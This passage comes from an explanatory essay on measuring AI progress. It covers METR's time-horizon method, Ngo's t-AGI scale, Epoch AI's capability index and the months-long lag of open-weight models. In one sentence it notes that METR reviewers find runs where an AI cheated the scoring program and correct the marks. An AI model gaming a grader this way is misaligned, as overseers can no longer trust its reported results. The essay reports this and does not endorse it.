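Removing the easy questions is a sensible way to tell the best models apart. But the testers chose the questions partly because they were hard for AI, so the 72% doesn't measure the share of research physics that AI can do.

Even a fixed test may not have a single finish line, because a model's score can depend on the software setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the test recorded that score with one setup and 62.7% with its standard one. People should agree on which setup counts before testing a model, because afterwards each side will prefer the one that suits it.

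*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Newman's argument. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that top its capability index. The job evidently involves more than the benchmarks cover.

But Newman also concluded that forecasts based on current abilities are likely to be too optimistic, and the recent record, as Todd describes it, contradicts this. A receding finish line makes forecasts too early only if forecasters fail to allow for it, and they can also overcorrect and predict a date that is too late.

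Some of his own examples are also out of date. In late 2024 he wrote that it would be nonsensical to give a general AI a task that needs extensive context. Since September 2026, the Artificial Analysis index has included a test built on office projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. Models don't necessarily do these projects well, but they are now compared on them.

### Ground nobody has surveyed

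A 2015 Guardian headline read, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver". In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell collects these forecasts, none of which came true. They had some basis, since self-driving cars had done well in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. By 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles on real roads, but Second Thoughts still judged them not ready for general use.

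Most driving is easy, but an enormous variety of rare situations held driverless cars back. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Pranksters found that they could disable a car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Engineers couldn't have listed all of these situations in advance, because a car has to cope with ordinary roads before it travels far enough to encounter a fire crew or a prankster.

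A chart of this progress can be misleading. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles, the target is one every million miles, and each tenfold reduction takes three years of work. Reaching the target would take 12 years but raise the share of miles without a mistake by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9999%. A journalist looking at the 99% would say that the car was nearly ready. Plotting the miles between mistakes on a logarithmic scale would be better, because it would show four equal steps, but readers still couldn't tell from the chart that each step takes three years, or be sure that the last one won't take ten.

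The work stayed hard for a long time but eventually succeeded, and Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

The picture of a race could allow for some tasks being harder than others if we knew which ones they were. The obvious guide is our own sense of difficulty, but it is a poor one. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought this was because seeing and moving evolved over a very long time, so people do them without noticing how much is involved. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person under a second. Mitchell thinks he vastly underestimated how much thinking such tasks involve.

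A task can also turn out to be easier for AI than expected. The experts who expected AI to prove publishable theorems around 2045 presumably judged the task by how hard it is for people.

### Runners who alter the course

Nobody can make a marathon shorter by running it well, but AI can help with the research that produces better AI. Suppose AI is 50 units from some endpoint and gains 5 units a year. At a steady pace it arrives in ten years. If better AI makes research 20% faster each year, the distance covered after $n$ years is

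$$5 \times \frac{1.2^n - 1}{0.2} = 25\,(1.2^n - 1)$$

and it reaches 50 after about six years. Now suppose each successive year's advances are also 20% harder to find than the last. The two effects cancel, and the wait is ten years again. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much AI helps and how fast the problems get harder, and neither follows from the distance.

Newman was doubtful about this feedback in late 2024. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, he granted that AI was writing 25% of new code at Google and helping to design its chips, but he presumed that most of the code was routine. He thought AI would need creativity and insight to lead its own improvement, and that giving it those abilities would still take human breakthroughs. His claim was about the systems of 2024, and testers now try to measure how well AI can improve AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on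 GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes this ability as one of eleven fields, alongside law, finance and chip design.

Leaders also make progress easier for the developers behind them. A developer can train its model on text written by a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from work it didn't do, much as a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind the leader. A follower may therefore be able to keep up with the leader without being able to overtake, and its rate of progress while following doesn't show how fast it would progress in the lead.

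### Who is ahead, and by how many months

The picture of a race works best for the lag between developers, because estimating that lag requires only the order of their models and the dates. People most often estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers.

Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Raschka measured the lag from the start of September, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first publicly available closed model to score that high. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. This method can't count better models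 that companies may have kept private.

When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, as it always does until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made on launch day understates how far behind the follower usually is.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin had predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on the day of Raschka's estimate. A forecast that the lag would stay at the four-month average Epoch AI measured in May would have been closer.

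The lag also depends on the ability:

- That four-month average is Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models on its general index.
- In October it put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records, and a month earlier about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.
- In July, when people were praising Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 for nearly catching up, it scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, where top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the result.

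The measured gap also varies with whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests, though the two sets of benchmarks may also measure different abilities.

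Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Insiders disagree about the size of the gap. In July 2026 an unnamed Anthropic executive, who had an obvious interest in a large estimate, put Chinese rivals 6 to 12 months behind. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded a model-ranking platform, thought the gap might be only two or three months. The Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed both remarks from Bloomberg.

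The gap between models is more informative in months than in points. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12 without any model getting worse. A lag in months doesn't depend on how the points are spaced, but it still depends on the choice of tests, and so does first place. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Kan and colleagues put Astra first on their own benchmark.

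In late 2026, open-weight models are about three months behind on a general index favourable to them, and probably six months or more behind in hacking. Anyone who quotes a single number for the gap should say which tests it comes from and its date.

### Other pictures

In the 1990s Moravec compared AI to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and harder skills on the hills. This image shows better than a race does that AI can reach many abilities at different times. But floodwater has the same level everywhere, while AI models have different strengths. In October 2026, six different models led the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index. The flood also doesn't account for a model getting worse at one skill while improving at others, as GPT-6.2 Sol did when its coding score dropped.

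Instead of a race, Newman pictures AI as a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He complains in Second Thoughts that people argue about whether AI is fast or slow and forget to ask how far it has to go. The main virtue of the speedboat picture is that it separates speed from distance. Like a race, though, it has only one route and one finish. It also assumes that AI has far to go, even though a speedboat setting out across a lake would look the same from the dock. Newman chose the ocean because of the number of tasks that AI couldn't yet attempt, and that number has been changing.

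Comparing AI progress to explorers filling in a map avoids most of these problems. Explorers can go in any direction, and two of them can each know places the other doesn't, like two AI systems that can't be ranked. Explorers who reach a mountain pass may find another range behind it, much as Newman describes. Blank areas on the map show where nobody has tested AI yet, as in the EFF's catalogue, which had room for problems without a metric.

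However, the map doesn't show which places matter. A large area on it may be desert, so somebody still has to decide that. The map also doesn't show how fast the explorers are going unless they record when each of them first reached each place. With those dates, people can work out the lag between any two explorers separately for each place.

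## Task length as a unit of progress

Dates alone don't show how large a gain was. METR, the organisation that publishes AI time horizons, measures gains in hours of human work, which most people would find easier to interpret than points on GPQA Diamond.

### Experts on a clock

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar scale two years before METR's first results. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, treats AGI as a matter of degree. A system counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms the majority of experts at the majority of mental tasks when the experts have time t for each one. His examples run from a second to a year:

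| Time for the experts | What the AI has to do better than they do |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in pictures, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, write short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Supervise large projects, write an operating system, make scientific discoveries |
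| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit, t, applies only to the people, not to the AI. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. In a comment under the post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, though he called the guess very haphazard. That rate is equivalent to doubling every 5.4 months. Some of METR's later estimates of the doubling time for software tasks are shorter than this, and others are longer.

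Ngo chose time because he thinks keeping a long piece of work coherent is very hard. People struggle with it too, and language models drift further from anything in their training the longer they go on.

One commenter objected that it matters what the person does with the time. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take someone a month, and AI could soon do it. But the commenter had also spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and thought language models would never be able to do that sort of work. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. The same commenter pointed out that a chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second could easily beat GPT-4. That one second doesn't include the grandmaster's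 years of practice, so a scale of human time also has to specify how much the human already knows.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR asks a narrower question than Ngo, namely how long a software task can be before an AI fails at it half the time. It measures this with a suite of tasks (228 since January 2026), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

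METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

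Next, the AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program and correct the marks. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For each AI, METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make its actual record most likely. Because an AI tends to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, METR gives each task in a family of $n$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

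Suppose an AI has a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is $\sigma(0.6 \times 2) = \sigma(1.2)$, or about 77%. For other lengths the formula gives:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

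The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4 / \beta} = 240 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{-2.31} \approx 48 \text{ minutes}$$

(METR writes its formula so that natural logarithms apply, and on that version the same slope is about 0.87.)

The 99% horizon of this AI would be only about 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable. But the horizon shortens quickly as the required success rate goes up, which matters to a buyer who can't tolerate mistakes.

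### Reading the number

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. When an AI succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person. For a task to count as long, its parts must also depend on each other. METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the problems between them. Debugging a complicated system is a long task because each repair exposes the next fault.

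At task lengths near its 50% horizon, an AI may consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If repeated attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% success rate suggests.

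METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers or employees in their first week. An employee who has known the code for years might need far less time, so an AI with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a working day.

### Results from 2025 to May 2026

METR first published its results in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR was already cautious about what this meant outside its tests, noting that the models of the day couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

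In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The new tasks moved the older models down and the newer ones up:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
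| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5 was 4.7 doublings ahead of the first GPT-4 on the old estimates and is 5.9 ahead on the new ones, about a quarter more, although neither model had changed. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, so the estimates for the years before 2023 still come from the old measurements.

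The rate of progress depends on the period as well as on the tasks. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Old | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times |

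A fall in the doubling time from 165 to 131 days means 26% more doublings a year. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell.

The models soon outgrew the new tasks too. In early March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that her forecast already looked much too low less than two months later, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

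Measuring progress by task length runs into saturation too. To find the length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails, but no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. The long tasks were also the least well measured. Of the 31 tasks listed as taking humans eight hours or more, METR had human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

### The November 2026 update

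On 20 November 2026 METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which the rest of its title says are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra has reached the level that Cotra gave only a 20% chance in January, though on different tasks from the ones she had in mind.

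The update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests for AI, which METR's researchers rated. Press accounts of those ratings are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. Perhaps a test can be good enough to pass without being one that METR would use.

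In all of these versions, the models are still weak at designing tests, and in Newsroom America's version they are improving. A doubling time can't be calculated from ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above", because they are steps on an ordinal scale. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

Training probably contributes to the gap between the two kinds of task. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's original tasks also had to be checkable by computer, so they came from the kind of work on which models were likely to improve fastest. OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and tasks set by OpenAI's own employees.

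### Whether equal multiples are equal distances

METR usually draws its chart with a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't establish that the two steps are equal improvements, even though hours are a consistent unit of time.

But measuring task length in equal units doesn't guarantee an interval scale of ability. In the high jump, every centimetre is the same size, yet going from 100 to 120 centimetres takes a beginner a little practice, while going from 230 to 250 would take a good professional past the world record. Similarly, hours measure the length of a task, and we don't know in advance how much more ability each additional hour requires.

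Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. They let the data choose the shape instead:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the AI's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The function $f$ is the same for every AI, and it can curve but never decrease. If $f$ were a straight line, this would be METR's model with the same slope for every AI.

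The line is fairly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty is 10 at 3 minutes, 11 at 30 minutes and 14 at 5 hours. The second step then takes three times as large a gain in ability as the first, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

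To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. The curved version did better than the straight one on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the choice of version made almost no difference.

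They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each AI's ability $\alpha$, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points landed almost exactly on METR's. So METR's chart may be a good picture of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

Equal steps in $\alpha$ multiply the odds of success on any given task by the same factor, so $\alpha$ is an interval scale in one sensible sense of "equal". The dispute among test designers showed that there are others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure tracks something related to AI capability but not identical with it, and may distort it. On his view, the exponential growth is a fact about task lengths, and nobody knows whether AI itself is improving exponentially.

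The best models passed the bend at 2 to 30 minutes long ago, so it is mostly of historical interest. The possibility of more bends at longer task lengths is more worrying. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than a day should stay on the same line. If $f$ is flat between a week and a month, horizons will rise sharply without much change in the models. If it is steep, horizons will stall while the models keep improving.

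### How much depends on the modelling

In March 2026 METR published an unusually frank account of how far its estimates depend on its own choices. It had just corrected a mistake, an extra term in the fitting that favoured shallow curves, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That prompted a search for other choices that might matter:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
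|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly 5 to 10% either way for others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. The estimate for Opus 4.6 changed the most, because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Most of the alternative estimates still fell within the confidence intervals, which were already very wide.

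When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The fitted curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%. If an AI fails a few of them, the whole curve has to become shallower to fit those failures, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks had therefore made its 50% horizon look longer. They had also made its 80% horizon look shorter, and in the altered record that horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

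The human times are rough too. METR found that four out of five individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five estimates are within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate. The tasks listed as the longest are probably there partly because somebody overestimated them. This inflates the horizons of the models that can do them, so the errors don't simply cancel out.

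Fortunately, the rate of progress is less sensitive than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too high by a factor $k$, every horizon is too high by the same factor, and

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h$$

All the points on the logarithmic chart move up together, and the slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, supports this. Errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting the people who failed would raise them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

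An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose AI appears to go from 1-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people 8 hours, there were only three doublings, or one every four months. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind, which is that stronger people may have done the harder tasks. Nobody outside METR can check this. If it is true, those tasks look shorter than they should, and AI has been progressing faster than the chart shows.

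The 10% figure also applies only to reanalyses of the same tasks. METR's change of tasks in January shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, and METR still considers the choice of tasks its main source of uncertainty. For anyone quoting a doubling time, the choice of tasks is therefore a bigger concern than the statistics.

### What counts as progress on this scale

Using task length as a unit assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of questions about videos and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which human time was a poor guide to difficulty for AI. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, but the horizons themselves differ widely. It expects them to differ by factors of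 hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work, in which case no single number of hours can describe what an AI can do.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In its 2025 paper, METR rated its longer tasks for sixteen kinds of messiness, such as novel situations and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI did worse on the messier tasks than their length alone would predict. But the trend over time was similar for the messier and tidier halves, which is some evidence that the growth rate of task length applies to messier work better than the task lengths themselves do.

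The horizon rises only when models can complete longer tasks, so it misses some kinds of progress. A model that does the same four-hour tasks for a tenth of the price has the same horizon, and so does one that writes better code for tasks the old model already passed. The measure is narrow, but its unit is easy to understand. Capability indexes give up such a unit to combine many benchmarks into one score.

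### A scale without a top

Ngo's scale has something like an endpoint, since a 1-year AGI beats experts at basically everything. METR's scale has no endpoint because there is always a longer task, and no horizon on it marks human level. METR could in principle measure a human horizon by finding the task length at which skilled people fail half the time, but its task lengths come only from successful attempts. Its chart can therefore show how much progress AI has made on software tasks and how fast, but measuring how much remains requires choosing an endpoint.

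It is easy to extrapolate from week-long tasks to year-long ones, but it isn't clear what the answer means. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of about 2,000 is a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or more than three years at the original rate of seven months. Even then, the AI would fail at half of the year-long software projects in the suite, and we would learn little about its abilities in medicine or management.

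Task length may also grow at a different rate in the future than it has so far. A commenter on Ngo's post expected t to grow slowly at first and then much faster, because AI that could do nearly every 2,000-second intellectual task would automate large parts of AI research. METR's horizons passed 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) well before 2026, but those horizons are the task lengths at which AI completes half of the tasks in a suite of software problems.

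## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

METR's horizons come from a single suite of software tasks, which soon became too easy for the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines whatever benchmarks people have run on each AI model. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

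$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
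|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark like ARC-AGI is better at separating similar models near its own level of difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

### Models that never took the same test

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Scores were available for only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Many pairs of models had no benchmark in common, so they had to be compared indirectly, through other models.

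Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | Not tested | 60% |

Turning the formula round gives the distance between a model and a benchmark, where $p$ is the score:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Old scored 50% on Easy, so it is level with Easy. Middle scored 90% on Easy, which puts it 22 points above Easy, and 20% on Hard, which puts it 14 points below Hard. New is 4 points above Hard. New is therefore about 22 + 14 + 4 = 40 points above Old, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that New would score 98% on Easy and Old 3% on Hard.

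The whole comparison depends on Middle. If its developer had tuned it for Easy and it had scored 95% there, New would appear 47 points above Old. The real index has many such links, so one odd score distorts it less.

In the example, we knew the slopes, but Epoch AI has to estimate them too. We could calculate the ratio of the two slopes from the scores of two models that took both tests. If the better model's odds of success are 3 times the other's on Easy and 9 times on Hard, then Hard's slope is twice Easy's, because $\ln 9 = 2\ln 3$.

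Fitting the model doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and on their scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 160 doesn't mean a third more capability than a score of 120.

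### What makes the steps equal

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. In its formula, a 10-point gain on any one benchmark multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But the factor is constant because Epoch AI assumed the S-shaped curve.

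A different curve would space the models differently. On the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice the gain in capability that going from 50% to 60% does, while on a straight line the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-curve. The two curves are similar in the middle of a benchmark's range, so with many overlapping benchmarks they would probably give similar scales.

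A different change is harder to rule out. Define a new capability $A = 2^{C/10}$ and a new difficulty $B = 2^{D/10}$. The original formula then becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{10\,\alpha_b}{\ln 2}$$

The new scale predicts the same benchmark scores for every model as Epoch AI's scale does, so no test result could show that one is better. Yet models that score 130, 140 and 150 on Epoch AI's scale would score 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 on the new one. The two steps between these models are equal on Epoch AI's scale, but the second would be twice as large as the first on the new scale.

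Ho and colleagues found that, on Epoch AI's version of the scale, the best models' capability rose in a fairly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year, even though the method uses no dates. Capability also rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing used in training. These regularities make forecasting easier and give the units a meaning outside the benchmarks, but someone who cares about something other than computing could still reasonably prefer another scale.

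### One model with three scores

Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The mathematics score means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with an overall score of 170.

The gap between Astra's two specialised scores is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those 6 points would multiply the odds of success by 3.5. A software company that chose its model by overall score would therefore pick Astra, even though Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering.

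The overall score also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. If testers published several more mathematics benchmarks and Astra did as well on them as on the existing ones, its overall score would probably rise without any change to the model.

Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but it still predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models better than expected at software and worse at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found a similar pattern as its second dimension, called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

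Developers can also tune models for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing the benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

A high overall score doesn't guarantee useful work either, as Hong's test of models on Epoch AI's own tasks showed.

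### Testing for acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated years of benchmark results, fitted a line with one bend and compared the slopes on either side. With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But in 38% of simulations, on average, it also detected an acceleration where there was none.

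On the real data, the rate rose in April 2024 from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast. This narrowly failed to count, because their own rule required a factor of 2.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with later cut-offs. Testing predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

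Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the tests couldn't establish an exact rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed steady progress. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

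### A safety rule that depends on a rate

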